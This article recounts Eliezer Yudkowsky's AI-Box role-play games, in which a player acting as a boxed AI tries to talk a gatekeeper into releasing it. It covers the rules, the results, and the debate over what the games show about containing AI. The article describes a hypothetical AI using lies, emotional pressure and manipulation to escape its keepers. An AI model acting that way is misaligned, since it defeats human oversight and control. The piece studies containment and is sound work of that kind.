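# Yudkowsky's AI-Box games for high stakes and the argument over what they show

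## What is the AI-Box game, and what did the first two rounds settle?

The AI-Box game is a two-person role-play about whether anyone could keep a dangerous artificial intelligence locked up. One player, the AI party, plays an AI that can affect the outside world only by typing messages to the other player, the gatekeeper, who has the power to release it. They talk in a private text chat for an agreed minimum time. If the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI, the AI party wins; otherwise the gatekeeper does.

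Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, came up with the game in 2002 and played the AI in the first two rounds, for $10 and then $20. He won both. He played three later rounds, with thousands of dollars reportedly at stake, winning the first and losing the next two.

At the time of the first games, Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had also started SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), the mailing list where he announced the games. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member describes it as an offshoot of an older list called Extropians, meant for ideas about future technology too unfamiliar for most people to think about coherently.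 Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects. By the early member's account, one of the biggest subjects was whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it would not.

### The argument behind the game

Boxing is one response to that danger. The programmers run the AI on sealed hardware, communicate with it through a single channel, and keep it there until it convinces them that it is safe. Yudkowsky had heard this proposal often, and his announcement of the games to SL4, *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), opens with the usual argument about it, written as a dialogue between two unnamed people.

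The first person proposes the box. The second grants that it might hold an AI dumber than a human, but expects a transhuman AI, one that thinks both faster and better than any person, to talk its keepers into opening it, however good the locks are. The first person doesn't see how talk alone could persuade someone who didn't want to release the AI. The second replies that the AI would make them want to. The first person insists that a keeper can always say no, and that nothing even a transhuman AI said could conceivably change that. So the second person offers to play the AI for at least two hours, and to pay $10 if the first still won't let the AI out at the end.

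Both accept that a keeper can type "no", but they disagree about whether a keeper who starts out determined to type it will stay determined. The boxer's confidence comes from not being able to think of a counterexample, which is weak support when the opponent is assumed to be much better at thinking.

The worry that an AI could not be contained predates the AI-Box game. A December 1999 message to the Extropians list, *Re: purpose of AIs*, discussed a "mild transhuman" with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times the writer's intelligence. The writer saw basically no way to keep it down, but allowed that it "might be a fair fight" if the AI ran on an isolated Linux machine, its only output was a text terminal, and its keeper was absolutely determined not to release it. The writer called this setup fairly unrealistic for a first transhuman AI. The AI-Box game starts from roughly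 the same setup.

Michael Wiik, an SL4 member, called the game ridiculous and asked what it would prove. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that various people had been saying they would build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them it was friendly. When he told them it could influence the humans around it however good the digital and physical security was, they said they couldn't imagine being convinced against their will. He meant the game to show that they were wrong. Another member, Colin Hales, thought an AI capable of arguing its way past a jailer would never be confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or proposing to box an AI after it had trained in contact with the world. He considered these proposals moot if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans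 can't keep the AI in.

Nobody had a transhuman AI to test, so a human played the part. That handicaps the side arguing that the AI would get out. If a human can persuade a determined keeper to let them out, a far more capable mind presumably can too. Hal Finney drew that inference as soon as he read the announcement. A human's failure to get out is much weaker evidence, because a transhuman AI might still succeed.

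Yudkowsky was nonetheless willing to let a defeat count. When Anders Sandberg suggested trying the scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him to label any results as role-playing. He explained that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance of winning, whereas in the experiment it "would have been a fair answer" if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance. A supporter of boxing who accepted those terms would have concluded more from a win than the logic supports.

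### The two games of 2002

Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, and David McFadzean was the second, in early July. Yudkowsky played the AI both times. The AI party owed the gatekeeper a fixed sum, which the rules call the handicap, if the gatekeeper did not release the AI. The handicap was $10 for Russell and $20 for McFadzean. Both released the AI and so went without the payment, but neither had to put up any money of his own. Yudkowsky later mentioned an even bet as a possible variant, while wondering why the AI party would need a larger handicap than it already had.

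Both men let the AI out. The second game was longer, or at least longer than people assumed. Finney had marvelled that anyone with a firm commitment could change their mind in just two hours, but Yudkowsky replied that McFadzean had held out for about four. The gatekeeper has to listen for two hours, and after that the AI party can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to talk. McFadzean stayed, although he could apparently have left after two hours with his $20.

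### The rules

Most later discussion of the game refers to a written protocol that Yudkowsky announced on 6 July 2002, just after the McFadzean game. The first two games were played without it, and the players had agreed only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum. In the protocol, Yudkowsky drew on his experience to set out what a proper game should look like. It has a set of rules for each player and a third set for both.

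The AI party may not use real-world rewards or threats to persuade the gatekeeper, and the handicap is the only real money allowed. Inside the story, the AI may promise "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the person playing it may not offer the gatekeeper $100 after the game, get somebody else to offer it, or hire thugs to make threats.

Release also has to be knowing and voluntary. It doesn't count if the AI party gets the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in reply to an unrelated question. Nor does it count if the gatekeeper makes a mistake that would obviously free a real AI, such as accepting the blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or granting "input-only" internet access that still lets the AI send out page requests. The gatekeeper has not yet lost the game, even though such a mistake may doom the world in the story. Yudkowsky wrote these rules to hold the AI party to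 the strong claim in dispute, that a transhuman AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". They make the AI party's job harder than a real AI's, since a real AI could pay its keeper in real money or simply persuade the keeper to accept the blueprint.

The gatekeeper's rules deal with the opposite claim, the one about being unable to imagine giving in once one's mind is made up. A gatekeeper who never engages would leave that claim untested, so most of these rules block ways of not engaging:

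- The gatekeeper must actually talk to the AI for the minimum time. Turning away from the screen and putting on classical music for two hours is out.
- The gatekeeper can't arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed the moment it argues for its freedom, at least not until the minimum time is up.
- The gatekeeper can't stall with demands that nobody could simulate. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI party can say "here's a cure", and within the game it is one. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI party can skip the story ahead a week.
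- The decision belongs to one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the recognised right to make it. A real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but Yudkowsky was not asking about janitors. The gatekeeper may make the AI answer objections from imaginary friends, but may not consult real ones or bring in a committee.

Yudkowsky listed variants that other people might try: committees, janitor-like gatekeepers, and Trojan-horse escapes ruled on by an outside judge. He said he didn't have time himself.

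The gatekeeper must keep talking but may otherwise do more or less anything. The rules permit "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced", and also stepping out of character. A gatekeeper can win by saying no for two hours without giving reasons, so the rules did not require Russell or McFadzean to debate.

The AI party may use any means of persuasion within the rules, including lies. Even an out-of-character phone call to vouch for the AI's honesty could be a tactic. Yudkowsky allowed deception because the keeper of a real boxed AI would have no way of knowing whether it was honest either. If an emergency comes up and the players need to trust each other, the AI party can concede.

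The AI party also dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs inside the story. A gatekeeper can't announce that the cancer cure killed all the patients, or that the source code shows hostile intent, unless the AI party says so. The assumption is that an AI this advanced could rewrite its own code and fake the appearance of its own thoughts. The gatekeeper also can't declare that the programmers built the AI to kill people. The gatekeeper can cancel this seemingly large concession at any time by disregarding the test results and the AI's history. The rules explicitly allow the gatekeeper to hear all about how the AI was made and still refuse to let it out.

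Wiik had noticed an apparent loophole. If the AI party may lie, its agreement to the protocol could be its first lie. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final word on what breaks the rules and must also send the email admitting to having let the AI out. The AI party therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent and, as Yudkowsky put it, "If you can get consent, that shows something in itself."

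Yudkowsky said that he had voluntarily followed the AI party's rules in both games, against Russell and McFadzean, but his word is the only evidence for this. He also said he wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

### Secrecy, and whom he would play

From the start, neither player was allowed to reveal anything about the conversation except the outcome, unless both agreed to say more. The published suggestions are that the players publicly announce the game and the size of the handicap beforehand, and that the loser publicly reports the result. A gatekeeper who has released the AI would send a message saying so, with a digital signature if possible.

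When list member Zero Powers asked whether people could now see the two conversations, Yudkowsky said no, and that the secrecy was part of the point. He didn't want everyone to read the transcript and decide they wouldn't have fallen for it. As long as the boxers don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, he wrote, they will have a harder time "logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". The protocol also gives a more ordinary reason for the secrecy, which is that neither player has to worry about embarrassment afterwards over the AI party's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy.

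The rule does what he wanted, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing what kind of persuasion worked, a point critics later emphasized.

Yudkowsky's stated policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI as part of their strategy for the Singularity (the expected arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence) and who said they couldn't imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them to let it out. This policy fits the game's purpose of upsetting confident predictions, since a gatekeeper who half expects to lose hasn't made one.

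But Finney wasn't sure that the first two gatekeepers, Russell and McFadzean, had meant it. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Finney (2002) wrote that they "*said*" they were firmly committed, with the emphasis his own. He asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, suggest reasons for holding firm, and publish the exchange. Readers could then judge how committed the gatekeeper had been without learning anything about the game itself. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, promised to suggest it next time, and added it to the page of rules. The idea was good but came too late for the first two games, so readers can judge Russell's and McFadzean's resolve only by what they said about it.

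If the two gatekeepers' accounts are truthful, each wrongly predicted how he would respond to a human opponent who could use only text. That seriously weakens the argument that boxing must be safe because the keeper can always say no. It doesn't show how often this would happen with other gatekeepers, or with someone other than Yudkowsky playing the AI. Yudkowsky wrote on the rules page that he sometimes called the game an experiment, but that its results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". He left readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence.

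## What happened in the games played for thousands of dollars, and why did Yudkowsky stop?

Yudkowsky's page of rules still lists only the two games from 2002, not the three later ones. His main account of the later games is a short passage near the end of *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), an essay for Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of. The essay is about how to approach problems that look hopeless, and its main example is his wins in 2002. He mentions the later games to warn that a person can try just as hard and still lose.

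By Yudkowsky's account, people started offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to let him out of the box. The one offer he quotes was for $5,000. The money tempted him, so he looked into whether these people could afford to lose it, then played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two, and "called a halt to it".

He gave no names or dates, and he didn't say whether anyone played for $5,000 or whether that was just an offer he remembered.

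Yudkowsky quotes several forum posts from the comedy website Something Awful, whose users couldn't understand why a gatekeeper would give up even $10. One claimed to be able to type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Another thought that either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky was "some kind of evil genius with creepy mind-control powers". Yudkowsky wrote that moments like these kept him going.

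### How the terms changed

In 2002, only Yudkowsky had money to lose. Gatekeepers who let the AI out passed up a prize, which was $20 for McFadzean and $10 for Russell. Under the offer Yudkowsky quotes from the later period, the gatekeeper pays if the AI gets out. A gatekeeper who gave in at $5,000 would have lost that much of their own money.

It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky owed anything when he failed. The $5,000 offer mentions only the gatekeeper's payment. In the comments on the essay, one reader proposed a bet in which both sides would stake money, $2,000 from the reader against $100 from Yudkowsky.

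Read literally, the 2002 protocol rules out a payment like this, because the only real money it allows is the handicap, but I don't think the departure matters much. The rule exists to stop the AI party from buying its way out, and a gatekeeper who will lose money by opening the box has more reason to keep it closed. Yudkowsky had also suggested an even bet himself, so the high-stakes games look like a harsher version of something he had already considered.

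The money also gave Yudkowsky a new reason to win. A win could now earn him thousands of dollars from the person he was trying to persuade, whereas in 2002 it had only saved him the price of a cheap meal.

Other parts of the format seem to have stayed the same. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, LessWrong's reference entry, all five games required the gatekeeper to listen for at least two hours, and the text of the conversations has never been made public. One of the later gatekeepers, Russell Wallace, wrote that he and Yudkowsky had followed "the spirit as well as the letter" of the protocol.

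The bigger change was that Yudkowsky dropped his policy of playing only committed advocates of boxing. He played people who offered thousands of dollars, even though they didn't seem to him "sincerely convinced" that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them. He thought they were just curious.

The reader who offered $2,000 in 2008 was one such opponent. He said a real transhuman AI could very probably persuade him, and he only doubted that Yudkowsky could. Beating him might have been harder than beating Russell or McFadzean, since he would have had $2,000 to protect. But it wouldn't have overturned a prediction about transhuman AI, as the original games were meant to do.

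### Who played, and how anyone knows

The names come from a later LessWrong comment that lists all five of Yudkowsky's games in order. The table combines that list with the other evidence for each game.

| Gatekeeper | Date | Money | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released the AI | Messages to SL4 at the time |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released the AI | Messages to SL4 at the time |
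| Carl Shulman | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Reportedly thousands of dollars | Released the AI | Recalled by Yudkowsky and Shulman |
| Russell Wallace | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Reportedly thousands of dollars | Kept the AI in | Recalled by Yudkowsky and Wallace |
| D. Alex | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Reportedly thousands of dollars | Kept the AI in | Yudkowsky's tally, plus the LessWrong list |

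The first two games are fairly well documented. Yudkowsky's page links to four messages about the Russell game and three about the McFadzean game, but has nothing comparable for the later three. In the 2008 essay, he doesn't mention whether anyone followed his own suggestions about public announcements for the high-stakes games. One reader asked in the comments for a citation giving the participants, the stakes and the statements of defeat, but nobody there supplied one.

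Most of the remaining evidence is the players' own recollections, which are consistent with each other. Shulman, who later worked at the Singularity Institute, wrote in a 2013 LessWrong discussion that his was the one game of the three that Yudkowsky won, and that it came before the two losses. This matches the order Yudkowsky gave in 2008. Shulman said he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he was interested in seeing Yudkowsky's methods, which makes his game an odd test of how high stakes affect a gatekeeper.

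In another comment, Shulman estimated that the outside stakes in the last three games were more than 100 times those in the earlier games. That would be more than $1,000 if the Russell game is the baseline, or more than $2,000 if the McFadzean game is. His estimate is consistent with Yudkowsky's "thousands of dollars", but it doesn't give a figure for any particular game.

The reported results seem fairly reliable. Yudkowsky volunteered two defeats that at least some of his readers hadn't heard about, and he had little reason to make them up. Wallace confirmed one of them. The evidence for the D. Alex game is the thinnest, because the list gives only a name and a result.

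Second-hand accounts are more precise but lack the evidence to support that precision. *AI-Box Experiment*, an unsigned web page, dates the offers to 2004 to 2005 and says that Yudkowsky stopped in 2005. The 2005 date may well be right, but the page cites the 2008 essay, which gives no dates for these games. The page also says that the written rules were introduced for the last three games, although Yudkowsky had published them in July 2002, just after the second. It mentions offers of "up to $5,000", which presents Yudkowsky's single example as a maximum.

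The dates and exact sums are unclear. The games took place after Yudkowsky wrote up the rules in July 2002 and before his October 2008 essay, and they could have been a few weeks or years apart. It's also unclear whether Shulman ever paid and, if he did, who received the money. One LessWrong commenter called the games a clever fundraising technique, which suggests that the money was meant for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky wrote only that the money tempted him.

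### Wallace's account of his game

Russell Wallace commented on *Shut up and do the impossible!* in 2008 and said a little about what it had been like to win. The secrecy rule kept him from discussing specifics, but he said there were "no cheap tricks involved".

A reader named David suggested that Yudkowsky would lose more often if the losing gatekeeper had to pay thousands of dollars. Wallace replied that he wouldn't have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than playing properly and finding out what would happen. Once the game began, he didn't have "spare mental capacity" to think about money. He joked that in an earthquake, he would probably have worked it into the scene before leaving the keyboard.

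I think this is good evidence about what was on his mind during the game, but weaker evidence about whether the money affected the result. A bet could make someone more determined before the conversation starts, even if he then forgets about it. Shulman suspected that both Wallace and D. Alex had cared more about the stakes than he did.

Another reader, who posted as anki, asked Wallace whether he had ever seriously thought about letting the AI out. Anki also asked what highest probability of release an observer able to see into Wallace's mind during the game would have given, and when.

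Wallace answered that he had treated releasing the AI as a serious question throughout, "but at no point was I on the verge of doing it". He wouldn't estimate a probability because he didn't like making them up without statistical data. Anki replied that "on the verge" was already a sort of probability estimate, and that it might mean only that the chance of release never went above about 90%.

This was a bit pedantic, but anki had a point. We learn from Wallace that he didn't win by refusing to consider the question, which the rules would have allowed, but not how far Yudkowsky moved him. Wallace could truthfully have written the same thing whether he briefly wondered about opening the box or came quite close to doing it.

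Wallace also described a belief that fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of these opponents as merely curious. He believed that no possible entity with only ordinary sources of information about him could persuade him to do arbitrary things over a text chat. But he said he didn't know what would happen if an AI had a full copy of his mind and a planet-sized computer to run experiments on it.

That is very nearly the conviction Yudkowsky had required of gatekeepers in 2002. Wallace wrote this after winning, so he may have been less sure beforehand, and he didn't say whether he favoured boxing as a way to keep AI safe. Still, Yudkowsky may have faced at least one opponent with something like that conviction.

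Ron Garret, who said he was playing the conspiracy theorist, asked how anyone could know that Wallace wasn't a persona Yudkowsky had invented. Wallace replied only that he hadn't let the AI out of the box. He was joking, but the point was reasonable, since an invented gatekeeper who let the AI out would have been much more useful to Yudkowsky.

### Why he stopped

In the essay itself, Yudkowsky says he stopped because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway. Both the losing and the desperation hurt, and the experience wrecked him for that day and the next. He doesn't say whether he means one of the two defeats or both. He calls himself a sore loser and thinks this helps keep him working on impossible problems.

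"Desperate" has a particular meaning in this essay. Yudkowsky ranks several kinds of effort, starting with steady self-improvement, then desperate effort, then extraordinary effort, which means leaving familiar methods behind, and finally the "shut up and do the impossible" of the title. He warns that desperation may not be enough, especially if it only means pushing harder in directions you already know. If he chose the word with that ranking in mind, he was admitting that he had fallen short of his own advice, but he may simply have meant that he felt desperate.

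Yudkowsky gave more reasons in the comments. Readers had been guessing how he won, and some guessed that he had threatened torture or got the gatekeeper to fake the result for the good of humanity. He wrote that he was "once again aghast" at how many people assumed he had no ethics.

He then explained that he'd had a private motive for the original games. He thought he had an ability that he could never test in real life, presumably because testing it would mean manipulating somebody. He was therefore unsure whether he was really giving something up by behaving ethically or just overestimating himself, and the AI-Box game let him find out. In 2002 he had told SL4 that he wanted to prove the advocates of boxing wrong, but he could easily have had both motives.

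Yudkowsky quit partly because he worried about what the games were doing to him, whether or not he won. Going all out against another person meant practising abilities that he didn't think he should practise. He admitted it had been fun to think in a way he'd never thought before, but "that doesn't make it wise".

Yudkowsky also stopped because it occurred to him that the gatekeepers probably hadn't understood what they were agreeing to, and that "there wasn't really informed consent". Until then, he had believed he had found a clever way to go all out against someone ethically, because the other person had agreed to it.

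The published rules warn the gatekeeper to expect lies and tricks. But a person can accept those terms without knowing what two hours of it will feel like, particularly if he is confident that nothing typed on a screen could affect him. The 2002 policy had selected for that confidence. The secrecy rule made things worse, because a new gatekeeper couldn't read an old conversation to see what to expect. Yudkowsky had checked that the high-stakes players could afford to lose the money, but he reported no similar check on whether they could cope with the conversation.

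One reader wrote that many people knowingly consent to things that would otherwise be wrong, such as BDSM, so Yudkowsky could surely find gatekeepers who understood what they were agreeing to. That might have answered his worry about consent, but not his worry about practising.

The reasons from the comments apply just as much to the games Yudkowsky won. He was practising the same abilities against Russell, McFadzean and Shulman, who presumably understood no better what they had agreed to. So I doubt that these reasons explain why he stopped when he did. By his own description, he stopped because of the losses. His ethical doubts may have come around the same time, or become harder to ignore once the games were making him miserable. Protecting his overall record of three wins to two seems an unlikely motive, since he could have done that better by never mentioning the last three games.

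### What might bring him back

On 9 October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a follow-up post inviting other people to play each other. He said he was out of the AI game himself, "unless Larry Page wants to try it for a million dollars or something". He was obviously half joking about Page, a co-founder of Google, but a million dollars was about two hundred times the offer he had quoted in the essay.

In the same post he asked the new players to announce every game and its bet beforehand, so that people would have some idea of the statistics even if some of the games fell through. He wanted the gatekeepers to state whether they thought a human-level mind could persuade them, and whether a transhuman AI could. He also suggested using verifiably real people if the players hoped to dispel his mystique. Much of this information is missing for his own high-stakes games.

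Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013, in a LessWrong discussion of a game between two other people. He described a harder version in which the gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends that he'll do so as soon as the game starts. The AI party gets one sentence in first. Yudkowsky gave himself "a decent chance of winning" even this version, if anyone offered him stakes huge enough to make him play again. The opponent would also have to be someone who thought they could keep a superhuman AI in a box. This condition had been part of the policy he dropped when the $5,000 offers came in.

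Another commenter brought up Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, and asked how large the stakes would have to be. When the discussion turned to approaching people who hadn't proposed a bet themselves, Yudkowsky said he expected them to be much less willing to lose the money. He added that higher-stakes games were hard enough already, since he had won only one of his three. He would be surprised if the approach worked on such people, and if it did, there would be "certain ethical issues".

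## Do the results show that people can be talked into anything?

Carl Shulman, the one high-stakes gatekeeper who released the AI, said in the same 2013 discussion that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a real reason outside the game to win, whether money or status. By his account, Yudkowsky got overconfident after their game, accepted more challenges and lost. Shulman said he would bet against Yudkowsky in a random high-stakes game, even one where the gatekeeper only hoped to boast online about winning.

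If Shulman is right, the games show that a clever talker can get some people to give up something they don't much care about, which is a much weaker claim than that people can be talked into anything. Other readers explained the wins by fraud, or by an appeal to the gatekeeper's own worries about AI, and either explanation would weaken the result further.

### Did money protect the winners?

Shulman's best evidence is his own indifference to the stakes. He only suspected that Russell Wallace and D. Alex cared more, and Wallace, who knows his own thoughts better than Shulman does, said he had no attention to spare for the money. But Shulman's claim also covers status, and a person can badly want to win without thinking about money. What D. Alex cared about is unknown.

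One commenter told Shulman that he hadn't taken the game seriously. His character was guarding a dangerous AI, so the character's stakes were enormous whatever the player's were. Another replied that the two kinds of stakes work differently. Inside the story, the AI party can persuade the gatekeeper that release would be best for the world, which leaves the gatekeeper no reason to refuse unless he also has a bet outside the story. On this view, the most realistic game involves no money, as long as the gatekeeper can get into the part.

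That is partly right. A real keeper who became convinced that an AI was safe would want to open the box, and nobody would fine them for it. But a real keeper who was only half convinced would be risking everyone's lives, and no role-player feels that fear. A $5,000 bet is a crude substitute for it, since the player loses the same amount whether the release was well-founded or foolish.

### Could the wins have been fake?

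Ron Garret, who had asked whether Wallace was an invented person, also complained more generally that keeping experimental data secret is "anathema to science". He thought the most likely explanation of the wins was a bribe, and imagined Yudkowsky sending the gatekeeper $500 and promising another $500 for a public admission of defeat. Garret called Yudkowsky one of the great unsung intellects of the time, but said that taking his honesty for granted was exactly the kind of bias the blog existed to overcome.

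Shulman later gave the best reply to the suggestion that Yudkowsky won by collusion. If Yudkowsky had faked his wins, he would have known that he had no special skill to bet on, and he would have had little reason to go on to play two games for large stakes, both of which he lost. The losses don't rule out a fake in 2002 followed by honest play, but they make repeated faking very unlikely. Shulman is also an unlikely confederate, since he has argued in his comments on the subject that Yudkowsky is less persuasive than people think.

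The secrecy still weakens the games as evidence. One LessWrong commenter said that people should learn about as much from them as from a show by Derren Brown, a magician who specialises in mind control and has trouble proving that his volunteers aren't in on the trick. Another replied that the games are better evidence than ordinary anecdotes because the players announced them before anyone knew the results. That applies at most to the two games of 2002, because nobody has produced an announcement for the other three.

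In 2024 a commenter suggested a way to check for cheating without publishing a conversation, which was to have a trusted third party read the logs and report only a few facts, such as whether the AI party had bribed the gatekeeper. Someone had already done nearly this for a 2013 game between two other players, reading the logs and confirming that both had followed the rules. There is no record of anyone doing this for Yudkowsky's games.

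### Did the gatekeepers do it for the cause?

In a 2008 comment, Silas Barta guessed that Yudkowsky had convinced gatekeepers that the public would take the dangers of AI more seriously if it saw a gatekeeper give in. A gatekeeper who already worried about those dangers might think that was worth $10. This explanation requires no fraud or mind control, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have had to convince anyone that releasing the AI was a good idea.

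Wallace answered Barta directly, saying there had been no cheap tricks. That doesn't fully settle the matter, because Wallace was describing a game that Yudkowsky lost, and people disagreed about whether Barta's idea counted as a trick. Garret thought it was within the letter and spirit of the rules. Another reader, who worked out a longer version, thought it arguably broke the rule against real-world stakes, so he or she didn't believe Yudkowsky had used it. A third compared it to faking the cloning of Sasquatch on the grounds that Sasquatch could, in principle, be cloned.

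Yudkowsky hints at his method in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, where he repeats something he had posted on the technology forum Hacker News. He denied using any especially clever trick and wrote, "I just did it the hard way." He adds that he didn't bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment. If he is telling the truth, it seems the gatekeeper didn't just pretend to be persuaded, though Yudkowsky might not have counted a sincere appeal to the public good as a violation.

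Barta's guess best fits Shulman, who later worked at the Singularity Institute. It fits the 2002 gatekeepers less well, because Yudkowsky picked them for favouring boxing and they had no obvious wish to see it discredited. Barta's guess and Shulman's theory both predict that gatekeepers will hold out when giving in costs thousands of dollars, so the two defeats don't favour either explanation. A release by somebody with no interest in the cause would be more informative. One commenter with no connection to the institute said for this reason that persuading him would count for more than persuading Shulman.

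### Why it wasn't mind control

In the comments on the same essay, a reader called Nominull tried to deduce the method by elimination. Nominull argued that Yudkowsky couldn't have a general way of making people do things, or he would never have to worry about finding donors for the Singularity Institute. If he had a sound argument for release, it would have persuaded him too, and he wouldn't regard weak gatekeepers as a problem. Nominull also doubted that he could simply fool people who expected trickery and could always say no. That left some kind of emotional or social pressure, in which the gatekeeper would rather open the box than be the sort of person who refuses.

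The point about donors is good but not conclusive. Yudkowsky said that he had ethical objections to using such abilities in real life, so he might have had them and chosen not to use them. The point about sound arguments is weaker, because an argument can be sound within a story without applying to the real world. A gatekeeper might reasonably release the fictional AI that the other player describes and still refuse to release a real one.

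Yudkowsky's two defeats are better evidence on this question, because two people refused to let him out even though he was trying as hard as he could and had a lot of money to gain. Shulman concluded that Yudkowsky had no persuasive superpower. He also still favoured boxing where it makes sense, so whatever moved him during the game did not convert him to Yudkowsky's view of it.

### What five games can show

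On LessWrong, one defender of the games supposed that only 1% of gatekeepers would ever give in. The chance of exactly three releases in five games would then be 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or a little under 0.00001. Adding the chances of four and five releases hardly changes this, so the actual record of three releases, or a higher number, would occur about once in 100,000 sets of five games.

If the reports are honest, that rules out the 1% figure for people like the ones who played, but it leaves the actual release rate very uncertain. If we treat the five games as a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 15% to about 95%.

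The evidence that money affected the outcome is much weaker than the raw results suggest. Yudkowsky won both games played for small sums and one of the three played for large sums. If money made no difference, his two losses were equally likely to be any of the ten possible pairs of games, and in three of those pairs both games are high-stakes. The chance of a split at least this lopsided, which is the one-sided exact p-value, is therefore 0.3.

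Shulman's indifference is a reason to move his game to the low-stakes group, which makes the record three out of three against none out of two. Only one pair in ten then fits, so p falls to 0.1, the lowest value that five games with two refusals can produce, however they are grouped. But moving a game after seeing its result can easily make the evidence look stronger than it is, even when the reason for moving it is sensible.

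Both calculations treat the gatekeepers as interchangeable, but they weren't. They had all volunteered, and people who volunteer to spend two hours arguing with a pretend AI may be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion. If so, 1% could be about right for everybody else. A commenter on a later game similarly wrote that LessWrong readers might be too capable of taking arguments seriously. But Yudkowsky had also chosen the 2002 gatekeepers because they were confident they would refuse, which could mean they were harder to persuade than the average person, or just worse at predicting their own behavior.

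The games are even weaker as a test of whether money matters, because the stakes and the players changed together. The later gatekeepers had proposed the bets themselves, apparently out of curiosity. If they were harder to persuade, the money might not have been the reason. Yudkowsky also decided when to end the series, and he did so after losing.

### Games played by other people

Results from more players would help answer this question. According to LessWrong's reference entry, Justin Corwin played 26 games as the AI, with no time limit, against people he approached himself. His series is valuable because these players hadn't sought out the game, as Yudkowsky's had. Unfortunately, the entry gives only a combined result for the two men, that the AI was released on many but not all occasions, and it doesn't mention any stakes.

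In October 2008 Garret also signed up to play the AI, saying he had an idea that would stop working if he told anyone what it was. He lost, though he thought he had put up a good fight. He didn't mention any money.

The best-known later player is a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost a game in January 2013 and said afterwards that winning was actually ridiculously easy. In September Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a user called SoundLogic. By the end of the month Tuxedage had lost two more games, which apparently made the record as the AI one win in four.

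Tuxedage had also changed the rules to forbid the gatekeeper from typing "k" after every message or browsing Facebook during the game, both of which Yudkowsky's version allows. This makes the game a fairer test of whether arguments and emotional pressure work on someone who is paying attention, but a worse test of whether a stubborn person can hold out by not engaging.

So many people wanted a game that Tuxedage raised the price from $150, plus $150 for a win, to $300, plus $450 for a win. A gatekeeper who gave in would then pay $450 more than one who didn't. Even so, Tuxedage advised gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any loss was a statistical anomaly.

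SoundLogic's second thoughts are more informative than the score. When readers asked whether releasing the AI still seemed like the right decision, SoundLogic was unsure at first and wanted to wait a week or so, but later said no. SoundLogic thought the wish to let the AI out was better described as a phase the game had brought on than as a momentary lapse, since it had "lasted quite a while".

Most of these conversations are secret, but pinkgothic (2015) published one, with the gatekeeper's consent, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. The game followed Tuxedage's rules, lasted two and a half hours and had no stakes. Beforehand, the gatekeeper put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%. He gave a real boxed AI a 25% chance of beating him and an 80% chance of beating the average person. He then let pinkgothic out. His bad internet connection left a gap in the log, which the two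 players filled from memory.

Publishing the log had roughly the effects that both sides of the secrecy argument would have predicted. One reader said that a person worried about unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper did, which is the response Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid. The same reader still found the log very convincing about what would happen with a real boxed AI. Another now thought it very likely that a sane person of average intelligence would let such an AI out. A third accepted that the result was real and was confused by it. The log seems to have persuaded more people than a bare announcement would have.

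Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, described a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had thought losing was impossible, played for about four hours and finished exhausted. The players dropped the usual $20 stake because it was too little to matter to Datawitch, a well-off software engineer, and Ra couldn't afford a sum that would. They kept the conversation secret because, as Datawitch reasonably argued, it would have been different without privacy. A gatekeeper who expects the log to be published has a reputation to protect, which adds another stake to the game.

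Readers of that post offered to supply the missing money. One would-be gatekeeper offered ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000 against the AI party's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. A second offered the same minimum. Someone who thought they had even a 15% chance of winning should want that bet, so a lack of takers would be some evidence that AI parties are not confident against a motivated opponent.

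Any release rate calculated from published games is probably too high, because people are more likely to write about a gatekeeper's surprising defeat than an uneventful win. Two readers in the thread mentioned that they had once won as gatekeepers, and one of them wondered how many others had never bothered to report such a predictable result.

### What controlled studies have measured

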